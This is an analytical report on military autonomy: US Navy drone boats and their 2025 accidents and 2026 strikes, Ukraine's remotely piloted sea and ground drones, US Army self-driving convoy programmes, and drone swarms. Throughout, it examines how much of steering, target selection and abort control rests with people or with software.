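The Navy's collection of small USVs grew from four to hundreds during 2025, an officer in charge of introducing them told Fletcher, who reported for Military Times from a naval conference in January 2026. Many are Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), made by BlackSea Technologies of Baltimore. A GARC is about five metres long, carries up to 1,000 pounds (450 kilograms) and has a range of 700 nautical miles at 22 knots, or about 32 hours of travel. A person can drive it by hand. According to Defense News' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026), a person can also pick a target vessel, which the software then follows by radar.

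The Navy awarded the GARC production contract in July 2024 and launched several of the boats from moving ships in March 2025, according to the U.S. Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025). That fact file still described the work as experimentation. It also covers an unarmed supply boat that rides low in the water, which the Marines have tried out in Okinawa, and wind-driven Saildrones that can watch an area for up to 100 days. The Saildrones looked for drug smugglers in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific in early 2025.

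How several boats work together depends mostly on software that the Navy can move from one type of boat to another. Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm* describes a demonstration in which eight small prototypes ran on a Navy package called Leviathan "with minimal human input". The package includes software for steering, perceiving the surroundings and controlling several boats from one station, as well as automatic target recognition, which can help with identification. The Navy has not disclosed whether the target recognition software may also select targets, and its announcement did not mention weapons. The Navy says that one operator can manage several boats this way, a claim examined in a later section.

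People run these boats in units much like those for crewed ships. Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron 1, in California, brings medium vessels into the fleet. U.S. Navy change-of-command notices show that its Divisions 11, 12 and 13 each have a commanding officer. Fletcher reported that three more divisions were about to form in San Diego. Division 32, which works mainly with GARCs, was formed in early 2026 and is probably one of them. Its sailors include robotics warfare specialists, a new Navy occupation, who operate and repair the boats.

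### The accidents of 2025

Two tests off California went wrong within about a month of each other. In one of them, on 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when somebody accidentally sent the drone boat a command that started its engine. It surged forward and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical treatment. The Navy stopped the test early and called in the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol, according to a DefenseScoop report in the AI Incident Database.

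In July 2025, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats, one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat, built by a rival company, hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed in the water on the other side. The two companies were Saronic and BlackSea. David Jeans of Reuters revealed the collision that August and obtained videos of it. Citing a dozen people familiar with the programme, he described it as one of a series of setbacks. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed.

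According to Marine Link, one person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a mix of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both companies declined to comment. If collision-avoidance software was running on the moving boat in July, it failed at one of its easiest tasks, avoiding a stationary obstacle. If the software was off, the collision is evidence about how the Navy ran its tests.

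In the towing accident, the boat obeyed a command that a person had sent unintentionally, and nobody was aboard to cut the engine. Software made no decision. An armed boat would need protection against that mistake too, however carefully its operators chose their targets.

### The competition for medium vessels

Small boats do not have the range for the Pacific. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said in October 2026 that what worked in Ukraine would be much harder to do across 5,000 nautical miles of ocean. The Navy therefore wants medium unmanned surface vessels (MUSVs). It asked for ships that could carry 25 tons of cargo for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots in moderately rough water, which would take 100 hours.

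In March 2026 the Navy replaced an earlier programme with a competition, which drew more than two dozen designs, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Blue Water Autonomy and Saildrone, which had taken part in the earlier programme, were not selected and sued. On 29 May the U.S. Navy (2026) named the seven companies that would go on to sea trials: Birdon, Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries, Leidos, PacMar Technologies, Saronic Technologies and Sea Machines.

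The trials tested whether each vessel could perceive its surroundings, navigate by itself while following collision-avoidance rules, and complete a long mission, as ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms* (2026) explains. All seven companies completed the trials, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026). On 29 September the Navy announced it would buy ten vessels each from Galliano, Huntington Ingalls and Saronic, at an average of $40 million per vessel. The first should arrive before the end of September 2027.

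It is hard to tell from this how well the ships performed. The Navy had promised $15 million to every company whose vessel passed. Military Times lists Birdon among the companies that finished, but it does not appear among the losing companies that received the money. Neither article gives the distance each vessel sailed, the number of near misses or the number of times a person had to take over. The Navy dropped the demands for high speed and refuelling at sea for the next round of trials, which it opened on 23 September. The acting head of the programme said he wanted to keep more companies in the competition.

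As the Navy and the trade press describe them, the trials tested sailing, not whether a vessel could identify an enemy or select a target. The ships may well carry weapons. According to a press report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the earlier programme's vessels were expected to carry a launcher in a shipping container, with four cells for missiles such as the Tomahawk. Ranger, one of the Overlord ships, fired an SM-6 missile from a modular launcher in 2021. The Navy's requirements put the control station ashore or on another vessel, so an operator there could give the order to fire. The Navy has not disclosed whether a person must order every launch.

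### An unmanned ship joins a carrier

The medium unmanned vessel Seahawk, Leidos's improved version of its Sea Hunter, moved from the experimental force to the operational fleet on 14 April 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según Leidos* (2026). It is now sailing with the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts, the first time an unmanned vessel too big to stow on a ship has deployed with a carrier group.

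The group left San Diego in late September, according to The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), but The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives the date as 8 October. Leidos had announced the deployment a month before that, when Seahawk was still practising with the escorts. On 11 September, Seahawk refuelled at sea from the destroyer USS Chafee.

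Software plans Seahawk's route and keeps it clear of other ships and restricted areas. Leidos also says that the vessel can switch to a backup communications link if its main one fails, and that it reached its waypoints in a test without satellite navigation. People can monitor it remotely and intervene. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026) reports the company's claim that ships running its software have steered themselves safely for over 14,000 hours and 200,000 nautical miles. One such voyage, in 2026, took Sea Hunter more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego. This is a lot of experience, but the totals come from Leidos and don't show how often a person intervened.

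Seahawk may not have any guns, though Hung Cao, the acting Navy Secretary, invited an audience in October to "imagine having more guns out there". When Leidos delivered it in 2021, Seahawk was unarmed and carried surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not published what it carries now. From what is known, Seahawk searches, and people on other ships decide how to respond to what it finds.

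### Did an autonomous swarm sink the Simpson?

In May 2026, Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) reported that the retired frigate USS Simpson was "the first to be sunk by an autonomous swarm". Its only source was Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* (2026), which is based on answers from the US Fourth Fleet and supports a much weaker claim.

The sinking took place on or about 28 September 2025, at the end of a multinational exercise called UNITAS. Defense One labels the exercise UNITAS 2026, though its own text dates the event to "last fall", and the label has since misled others about the date. A crewed warship, USS Cooperstown, launched four aerial drones and one USV, which together made three strikes on the Simpson. Those strikes were part of a larger live-fire attack. National Security Journal (2025), which had to guess the ship's name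 at the time, described coordinated missile and gunnery strikes. The drones therefore helped to sink the Simpson, but nobody has published evidence of how much of the damage they caused.

There is also no evidence that the drones were a swarm. Five drones made three strikes, so some of them probably did not attack, and at least one of the aircraft spent part of the exercise photographing ships to train recognition software. The Fourth Fleet did not say that the drones coordinated with one another or took over each other's jobs. Small Wars Journal also reports that a data centre aboard the Cooperstown processed images of more than 20 classes of ship, but according to the Fourth Fleet, a hurricane and other delays kept the equipment from handling much of the data.

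People chose the target, at least in the sense that the Navy had picked an empty hulk to sink before any drone took off. The Fourth Fleet says officers commanded the exercise mainly from an operations centre ashore, where a robotics coordinator was "monitoring the status" of each unmanned system. It does not say who authorised the strikes, who steered the drones in their final approach or whether anyone could have called them off. The Navy's account fits either a person approving every strike or software handling the attack once someone had directed it at the Simpson.

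### Bandar Abbas and the Peleliu

The United States first used drone boats in combat on 12 July 2026. Three Corsairs, boats about seven metres long made by Saronic, hit the naval base at Bandar Abbas in Iran. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said the target was a maintenance facility for submarines and ships. The month before, another Corsair had picked up two Army pilots from the sea off Oman after their helicopter came down.

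A Corsair can run by itself or with a person supervising it remotely, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026). New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) reports that the three boats came from different directions "under autonomous control" and met beside a laid-up midget submarine before exploding. Central Command's statement, which the article reproduces, does not mention how the boats steered.

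Even if New Atlas is right, the boats need not have been autonomous weapons. Because a dock doesn't move, an officer can select it from a photograph days ahead and enter its position, and software can then take the boat all the way there without choosing a target. The boats would have been autonomous weapons if they had been sent into the harbour to find a submarine and had picked this one themselves. Central Command has not said whether an operator watched the approach or could have stopped it, which would have mattered if dockworkers had been standing there.

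Five days later, off Hawaii, Division 32 used a GARC to attack the former USS Peleliu, an old assault ship that American and allied forces were sinking for practice. Reports disagree about how many boats attacked and how they were controlled. Newdick (2026), in *Navy’s GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu*, cites an unnamed source who said that two GARCs took part but only one attacked, using Anduril's Lattice, a full autonomy package, from beginning to end. In this account, the other GARC filmed the damage. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Deploys Ukraine-Style Kamikaze Sea Drones During Pacific SINKEX* (2026) says that both boats exploded against the hull and calls them "Navy-piloted".

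Newdick's version is more detailed, and the film of the damage is consistent with a second boat having stayed behind to inspect it, but his account relies on one anonymous person. The two descriptions of the steering might both be partly true, if a sailor supervised software that did most of the driving. Either way, the exercise was an easy test of target selection, because the Peleliu was a huge, uncrewed ship that could not move or shoot back, and everyone involved knew it was the target.

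### Ukraine's boats have pilots

Ukraine has far more experience than the United States of attacking with drone boats, and it has mostly controlled them remotely. Yemen's Houthi rebels used an explosive boat earlier, hitting a Saudi frigate in January 2017, but Ukraine used such boats in a sustained campaign. Together with missile strikes, Ukraine's boats drove much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet from occupied Crimea to safer ports.

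The best-known type, the Magura V5, is about five and a half metres long and sends video to its operator over a satellite link. The operator steers the boat, looks for ships, identifies one, chooses it as the target and drives the boat into its side. On the night of 31 January 2024, several Maguras attacked the Russian missile boat Ivanovets, one after another, and sank it. When each boat has its own pilot and the pilots talk to one another, people are coordinating the attack, even if it looks like a swarm from outside.

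Remote control works better at sea than over a trench. No hills or buildings block the signal, and a jammer on the target has more trouble disrupting a satellite link because the signal comes from above. If the link still fails, software can hold the boat's course until it is restored.

Ukraine has also put anti-aircraft missiles on Maguras and says that they shot down a Russian helicopter in December 2024 and two fighter jets in May 2025. The operator chooses the aircraft and launches a fire-and-forget missile, and afterwards still controls the boat but cannot redirect the missile. In October 2025 Ukraine's security service presented a new version of its larger Sea Baby boat with what it called AI-assisted targeting to tell friend from foe. This kind of assistance does not remove the operator, but the service has not published enough to show how much of the choice of target the software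 makes.

### Turkey and China

Turkey's Albatros-S is designed to operate more like a swarm. Its maker, the state-controlled defence company Aselsan, says this small, fast boat can travel in formation and divide tasks with others of its kind. The evidence for it still comes from demonstrations, and there is no reliable public report of its use in combat. Ukraine's boats, by contrast, have successfully attacked warships with a person in control. Aselsan's general descriptions of group attacks do not make clear whether an operator must select each Albatros-S target.

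Most of what is publicly known about Chinese drone boats also comes from demonstrations and exhibitions. In 2018 the company Yunzhou Tech released a video of 56 small unmanned boats holding formation in calm water near Zhuhai and steering around obstacles. The video showed no attack. Chinese shipbuilders have since exhibited armed vessels, including the JARI, a 15-metre boat with a gun, missiles and torpedoes, and a much larger successor that appeared at the Zhuhai air show in 2024. Exhibiting a boat does not show whether a sailor or a program aims its gun, and China's navy has not published its rules for either vessel.

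In the table below, "undisclosed" means that no public account settles the point.

| | Steers | Searches | Identifies | Selects | Engages | Can abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARACaS boats, 2014 and 2016 | Software; remote operators for some boats in 2014 | Software | Software, with a person watching | Person, for any real attack | Nobody fired; a sailor would have decided | Person |
| Leviathan boats | Software | Software | Software can help | Undisclosed | No weapon reported | Undisclosed |
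| Seahawk with the carrier | Software; people can step in | Software and remote crew; division undisclosed | Undisclosed | No weapon confirmed | No weapon confirmed | No weapon confirmed |
| Defiant | Software | No combat role reported | No combat role reported | No combat role reported | No combat role reported | No combat role reported |
| New medium vessels | Software, under a control station elsewhere | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
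| Drones against the Simpson, 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | People chose the hulk beforehand | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Corsairs at Bandar Abbas, 2026 | Software, in one report; officially undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Probably people, beforehand | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| GARC against the Peleliu, 2026 | Software or a remote pilot; reports conflict | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | People chose the hulk beforehand | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
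| Ukraine's Magura | Remote operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator; any missile guides itself after launch | Operator, while the link lasts; not after a missile launch |
| Albatros-S | Software, according to its maker | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Chinese armed boats | Remote operator or software; division undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

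## How far has the automation of army convoys got?

A supply convoy is a line of trucks that carries fuel, ammunition and food to troops. It often has to use the same few roads, where an enemy can wait for it, and every truck normally has at least one soldier in the cab. Insurgents' roadside bomb attacks on American convoys in Iraq and Afghanistan helped to start the US Army's search for kits that would let ordinary trucks drive themselves, according to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023). The search has gone on for about two decades, but soldiers still drive the Army's supply trucks except in trials.

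A self-driving truck also doesn't have to wait for a driver to rest. After a long haul, which can take 17 hours, it could set out again as soon as it was loaded. Army Secretary Mark Esper said in 2018 that the technology could free soldiers for the front line. But Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton write in *The Future is now at JRTC* (2021) that the Army did not mean to shrink its truck companies. The spare drivers would rest, guard the convoy or do other work.

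### How a truck follows a leader

Army convoys use a version of the leader-follower method described earlier for swarms. A person usually drives the lead vehicle, and the unmanned ones follow its path. All the trucks carry the same kit, so any of them can lead. The kit lets software control the steering, throttle and brakes, and it includes cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

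As the soldier in front drives, the kit records landmarks along the way, such as telephone poles, rocks, kerbs and potholes, and sends them to the trucks behind. Each follower detects the same landmarks and compares its distance from them with the leader's. In an example from Breaking Defense's *Army Wants 70 Self-Driving Supply Trucks By 2020* (2018), the leader passes 1.9 metres to the left of a pole and the follower passes 1.8 metres to the left. The follower has drifted ten centimetres to the right, so it steers back.

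Between landmarks, the follower uses inertial navigation, which works out a position from the truck's own measured movements and needs no outside signal. The average error is ten centimetres after 100 metres and, if it grows steadily, about 1.6 metres after a mile. Alberto Lacaze, president of Robotic Research, the company behind the software, said that one landmark a mile would be enough in most areas. In GPS World's *Developing systems to automate moving groups of trucks*, he also says that followers should ideally stay within a tyre's width of the leader's tracks, which helps on a road that engineers have cleared of mines. If the error does grow steadily, staying that close would take a landmark every few hundred metres.

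If the radio fails, a follower can watch the truck ahead instead. *Constant Time-Delay Leader Following with Neural Networks and Invariant Extended Kalman Filters* (2026) explains that the follower must then measure that truck's position and heading, track its own movement, and combine the two to reconstruct the path. This works only while the truck ahead is in view. The Army wants gaps of hundreds of metres so that the convoy is more likely to survive an attack, and at that distance a bend or a cloud of dust can easily hide the truck ahead.

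Wide gaps make it easier to keep the right distance. *Sharing the Load* (2025) cites a convoy of two or three jeep-like vehicles that drove on gravel at about 30 km/h with gap errors of less than ten metres. Such an error could cause a crash between commercial lorries, which drive close together to save fuel, but it hardly matters between army trucks 200 metres apart.

Following vehicles that adjust their speed to radio messages need most of the messages to arrive. *ConvoyNext* (2025) tested this with three one-sixth-scale vehicles on an oval eight metres long. When a tenth of the messages were lost, the error in the gap between vehicles doubled, though the vehicles stayed under control. When half were lost, the followers overshot the corners.

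A follower also has to watch the road, because it can change after the leader has passed. If ten trucks drive 300 metres apart at 40 km/h, the convoy is 2.7 kilometres long, and the last truck reaches any given point about four minutes after the first. By then a car may have broken down in the way. The software has to avoid the car without stopping for tall grass or dust, and telling these apart is hard for computers, though easy for people. If a truck gets stuck, a soldier takes over and drives it round the obstacle.

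The driver of the lead truck also has to allow for the trucks behind. *Modeling and Development of Operation Guidelines for Leader-Follower Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator Vehicles* (Hu and Tang, 2020) studied pairs of roadworks trucks in Missouri, in which an unmanned truck follows a crewed one and shields it from rear-end crashes. At a junction, the driver must wait for a gap in the traffic long enough for both trucks. Otherwise cars may cut in between them and make the system fail. The Army's follower trucks don't stop at stop signs or turn left by themselves, so they are poorly suited to towns.

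A follower that loses both radio contact and sight of the truck ahead can finish the path it has already received, after which it is usually safest to stop. In an ambush, though, stopping leaves the truck exposed to the attackers. Tadjdeh reported in *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology* (2022) that Robotic Research has worked on "safe harbor" functions, which determine what a truck does during an attack or after a sensor failure. If the leader breaks down, the next truck can take over only if there is a soldier in it to authorise the change.

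### What a truck needs without a leader

The lead driver chooses a route and shows that a truck can get through by driving it. The simplest way to do without the driver is to replay an old route. Lacaze said his company had already shown that a truck could follow the route a leader drove a month earlier, as long as enough of the landmarks were still there. But in that month somebody may have blown up a bridge or buried a bomb. Bernard Theisen, an Army robotics engineer, told GPS World that military designers have to assume "no comms, no prior data, and no infrastructure".

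Off the road, software also has to plan beyond the range of its sensors, or it may steer the vehicle down an easy slope to the edge of a ravine. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) trained software on satellite images, aerial surveys and records of human driving to estimate where a vehicle can go. On seven test routes, the operators of a robot vehicle had to step in about 85 per cent less often than when it planned from its own sensors alone. They still had to step in sometimes, which is a problem on routes that the Army wants to keep soldiers away from.

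Closer to the vehicle, the software must determine whether the ground is passable, even where a bush or a rise hides part of it. *TravSUITE* (Triest and Shaban, 2026) describes software that fills in the hidden parts of its map and accounts for the uncertainty in those parts. In tests on a real vehicle, the two measures together cut navigation errors by 80 per cent.

The vehicle has to do all this computing on board, because radio and satellite signals are unreliable off road, and it has to be fast. *AlphaTruck* (2026) presents a one-fifth-scale truck that drives itself over rough ground at 6 to 10 metres per second. Above about 10 metres per second (36 km/h), movement blurs the truck's sensor data, and its sensors don't reach far enough ahead for it to react in time. A loaded army truck takes longer to stop, so with similar sensors it might have to drive more slowly.

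Without satellite positioning, a truck on its own can use inertial navigation and landmarks, as a follower does, but it must find the landmarks on an existing map. Nobody is there to notice loose rubbish, trampled grass or freshly dug earth, which are signs of a bomb or an ambush. In 2018, people still spotted these signs better than software did.

### The convoys of 2014 and the trucks at Fort Polk

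The US Army ran a convoy with no drivers in 2014, but later went back to putting a driver in the lead truck. The convoy used the Autonomous Mobility Appliqué System (AMAS), a kit developed with Lockheed Martin for existing trucks. In January 2014, at Fort Hood in Texas, three driverless trucks handled oncoming traffic, pedestrians and obstacles at up to 25 mph (40 km/h). The U.S. Army (2014) reported that on 29 May seven trucks drove in convoy at up to 40 mph (64 km/h) on a Department of Energy site in South Carolina. The lead truck was also unmanned, according to Lockheed Martin (2014).

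The Army hoped to make the technology available by 2020, but that year it was only starting another trial, as part of a project called Expedient Leader-Follower. The project began in 2017 and put Robotic Research's software on the Palletized Load System, a large truck made by Oshkosh. Both companies told Breaking Defense in 2018 that they could take the driver out of the lead truck if the Army asked. An Oshkosh manager said the obstacle was acceptance, not technology. The companies had an interest in making these claims, and the AMAS demonstrations had taken place on government sites without an enemy.

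In September 2020, the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, began a year-long trial with 60 trucks. Reports differ on how many trucks followed each lead truck. GPS World says normally three, Military Times (2021) says typically nine, and Johnson and colleagues say four, with nine as a goal for the 2030s. Four is the most reliable figure because Johnson commanded the company.

By April 2022 the trucks had covered more than 281,551 miles, about 6,162 of them with a safety driver aboard and 2,115 with nobody aboard, according to Aerotech News' *Autonomous vehicles make debut at the National Training Center* (2022). The driverless share was less than 1 per cent, and soldiers presumably drove most of the rest manually. An exercise in the California desert that month added almost 200 driverless miles.

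Safety approval was one obstacle. The Army updated the software every 90 days, but Lacaze complained that government testers wanted hundreds of thousands of miles of driving before they would approve a change. The driverless miles at Fort Polk totalled only about 2,000.

The Army had planned to equip all six of its active-duty Palletized Load System companies with robotic trucks, but in 2023 it closed the project and paid contractors to turn the robotic trucks back into ordinary ones. Robotic Research said it had received $53.1 million for the last 60 months of work. The Army still wanted self-driving trucks, but it now intended to buy a commercial kit rather than develop its own.

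### The second attempt

The Army's current programme is the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S). In 2023 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, opened a competition called GEARS (Ground Expeditionary Autonomy Retrofit Systems) to find a kit for the programme. Entrants had to be able to convert up to six existing trucks within a year and at least 50 within two and a half years.

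In December 2023, three companies received agreements worth $14.8 million to build four prototypes each, and the Army could order up to 41 in all (Higgins, 2023, *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System*). The kit must let a truck travel in a convoy, follow a planned route by itself or be driven remotely. The human role therefore depends on the mode, which a commander can change from one trip to the next.

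By early 2025 the Army had narrowed the field to Carnegie Robotics and Forterra, formerly Robotic Research. In Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025), Major General Michelle Donahue forecast that truck companies would move 50 per cent more supplies with the system.

Carnegie Robotics won, and in June 2026 the U.S. Army (2026) asked it, without competition, for a proposal for a ten-year production contract. The Army aims to give a unit its first prototypes by the middle of fiscal year 2027, or about spring 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. Until soldiers use the prototypes, it will be hard to say whether a commercial kit works better than the one the Army gave up.

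### The October 2026 guidance

On 1 October 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the Army to speed up its work on autonomous systems. His memo came one day after Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's plan for a joint command for unmanned warfare. According to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), Telle ordered a new Army command and a single office to buy the most important systems. Planners must also work out how to fit autonomous systems into at least six kinds of unit: aviation, armour, artillery, engineers, training and sustainment (supply and support).

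The published list of systems that Telle wants in service first, by fiscal year 2028, includes combat vehicles, artillery and minefield-clearing machines. It includes no trucks, and the only resupply systems it names are watercraft. On 13 October, General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, chose an existing headquarters to become the new command. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) lists the command's first trials, which include an unmanned watercraft company and a minefield-breaching company but no truck company. LaNeve said the command would also develop logistics formations.

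Since then, soldiers have mostly tried out smaller vehicles. In November they tested supply and evacuation robots from six companies in Hawaii, and evaluators found that some were top-heavy or could not move well enough over the terrain. Officials said the companies would have about 45 days to improve their machines before another assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*. Cold-weather tests of supply robots are to follow in Minnesota, according to Peck's *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (2026).

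The Army is starting cautiously even on its own bases. Five companies are competing to provide self-driving cars and vans for errands there (Nieberg, *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*, 2026). For the first few weeks at Fort Benning, people drive the vehicles to map the routes.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's army uses small ground robots to supply troops at the front and bring back the wounded. Operators under cover commonly drive them by remote control, watching through the robot's camera and usually steering one at a time. Because the operator judges the ground and decides what to do about a crater or a fallen tree, the robot doesn't need most of the software described above. It does need a radio link, and a robot carrying a wounded soldier can't simply stop and wait if the signal fails.

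A Forterra spokesperson told Military Times that the company has completed 88 casualty evacuations in Ukraine (*Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions*, 2026). The figure shows that ground robots are evacuating casualties in a war, but not how many attempts failed or how much of the driving was automated.

The US Army wants robots for the same journeys, but with more automation. An officer said at the Hawaii tests that it can take four soldiers to carry one wounded soldier. In August 2026 the Army chose six companies to supply four prototypes each for the last stretch to the front line, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program*. A unit will try them in early 2027. If the software fails under jamming or in mud, the Army may also end up with remote control.

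### When the vehicle carries a weapon

A supply truck performs none of the engagement steps and, like an unarmed supply boat, falls outside the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The main risks are that the truck hits someone, drives into an ambush or is captured with its cargo. Taking drivers out of the cabs protects them but may leave fewer people to fight off an attack, so the Army plans to put some of those drivers in guard vehicles.

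The same software can also drive armed vehicles. In 2022, a Robotic Research executive told Tadjdeh that the leader-follower kit was already going onto "weaponized systems". Soldiers had also tried it in the Robotic Combat Vehicle programme, the Army's attempt to build unmanned armoured vehicles to fight alongside crewed ones. In 2018, the Army intended people to control its armed robots remotely at first, especially when the robots fired. Software might later take over the driving while a soldier elsewhere searched for targets using the vehicle's cameras, identified and selected one, and fired.

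Under that plan the vehicle would not be an autonomous weapon, but its mistakes could do more harm than a truck's, which delay or prevent a delivery. If an armed vehicle takes a wrong turn, its operator may see a street full of people and mistake them for the enemy. The software also has to recognise people to avoid running them over. Engineers could turn the vehicle into an autonomous weapon, without changing how it drives, by connecting that function to the gun and letting it choose whom to shoot.

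The Army cancelled the Robotic Combat Vehicle in 2025, before it had entered regular service. That spring, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the Army to get rid of "outdated, redundant, and inefficient programs", according to Military Times' *SecDef wields axe to brass, HQs, formations to fashion leaner Army* (2025). The Army remained interested in armed unmanned vehicles, which Telle's list of October 2026 puts ahead of trucks.

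Companies are also moving truck software onto fighting vehicles, with some difficulty. BAE Systems is fitting Forterra's software to a tracked armoured carrier. In Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Rolls Out New Autonomous AMPV, Plans For Initial Demo* (2026), a BAE manager said that wheeled vehicles slow down to turn but heavy tracked ones need more power, which the software did not allow for.

Forterra has also combined its driving software with a gun. Its MAUL is a Ford pickup that clears mines by firing a line of explosives ahead of itself. During an exercise at Fort Bragg in August 2026, the MAUL drove itself while its automated turret destroyed attacking drones. Neither the Army nor Forterra has made clear whether a soldier approved each shot. If the turret selected the drones itself, it was an autonomous weapon.

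| | Steers | Searches, identifies and selects | Engages | Can abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-follower trucks | Person in the lead truck; software in the others | No weapon | No weapon | Soldiers in the convoy can take over the driving |
| ATV-S trucks | Software or a remote driver | No weapon | No weapon | Remote driver, in that mode; otherwise undisclosed |
| Ukraine's supply robots | Usually a remote operator | No weapon | No weapon | Operator can halt the robot while the link lasts |
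| Robotic Combat Vehicle, as first planned | Remote operator, later perhaps software | Operator | Operator | Operator, while the link lasts |
| MAUL at Fort Bragg | Software | Undisclosed | Automated turret | Undisclosed |

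## Where have swarms been used or tested on land and in the air?

Ukraine has used small groups of coordinating drones in combat, usually about three at a time. Much larger swarms have flown in trials and demonstrations, but generally without weapons.

How far to trust an account depends on who gives it. Reports of combat use describe real conditions, but they usually come from one side in a war, and outsiders can rarely check them. In a military trial, officers see what the drones do, but they choose the place and the targets and publish little of what they see. A company's demonstration is the weakest evidence, because the company decides which flights the public sees.

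### Gaza in 2021

Israel may have been the first country to use a drone swarm in combat. In 2021, Israeli military officials told local media that a swarm of small drones had located, identified and attacked militants in Gaza, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The Straits Times reports that the drones' task was to track down Hamas groups firing rockets.

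Neither article says how many drones took part, what they decided by themselves or whether an operator approved each attack. It is also unclear how the drones communicated with one another, so an outsider can't tell whether they were a swarm or several drones flown by pilots in the same room. The Israeli military does not seem to have discussed swarms since, and it declined to comment to the Journal. Some drone experts suspect that the technology ran into problems, though secrecy would explain the silence equally well.

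### Ukraine's small groups

Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, Ukraine, makes a system called Pasika ("apiary") for first-person-view (FPV) drones, the small aircraft that pilots normally steer by watching live video. Pasika drones find their own way to an area that the operator has set and circle there, keeping in touch with one another by radio. The operator identifies the targets and tells the drones to strike them. A Pasika group is therefore a semi-autonomous weapon, even though nobody steers the drones while they wait overhead.

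An operator in Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Samosud, said Pasika had been highly effective at stopping massed Russian assaults that individual drones might have been too slow to halt. That is plausible, since drones already circling nearby don't have to fly out from the launch site. But it is one user's opinion, and The Straits Times doesn't give the dates of the attacks or the number of drones.

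Ukrainian forces began using software from another Ukrainian supplier, Swarmer, in about autumn 2024. They first used it to lay mines, and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. A Ukrainian officer told the Journal that his unit had used it more than a hundred times, typically with three drones, and that other units had used it with up to eight. The company says it has tested the software with 25 drones.

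In a common mission, one scout and two bombers attack a Russian trench. The operator assigns the drones a zone to search for an enemy position, and the scout plans a route for the bombers. Software on the drones then decides which bomber will release its bombs and when. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarizes the Journal's report and adds some detail, the choice depends on each bomber's distance from the target, battery level and remaining bombs. A bomber may carry up to 25 small bombs.

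The accounts differ on who selects the trench. In *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video, which puts the operator in the loop. The Straits Times also reports that the operator finds the target with the scout. But in the Journal's account, the operator gives the command to engage "when it is spotted", which could mean that the operator gives the order beforehand and the software picks the trench. Swarmer says that a human makes the final decision to attack. The operator probably selects the target, at least in the missions described to reporters.

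Stopping an attack is harder. The operator can abort the mission, but can transmit to the drones only once a minute, which makes the signals harder for an enemy to disrupt. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in that time. The drones also keep attacking until their software classifies the target as destroyed. If the soldiers in the trench are trying to surrender, the operator has to notice this in the video and may then have to wait for the next transmission to abort the attack.

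*Drone Swarms Go to War* calls swarms "a battlefield staple" in Ukraine. RUSI, a London defence think tank, disagrees. Its paper *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) finds that nobody has used swarms there on a meaningful scale, and instead describes current technology as one operator controlling several vehicles. The published numbers support RUSI's view. A hundred missions with three drones each come to 300 flights, while Ukraine built more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Other units also have Swarmer's software, but they would have to use it far more than that to reach a meaningful scale.

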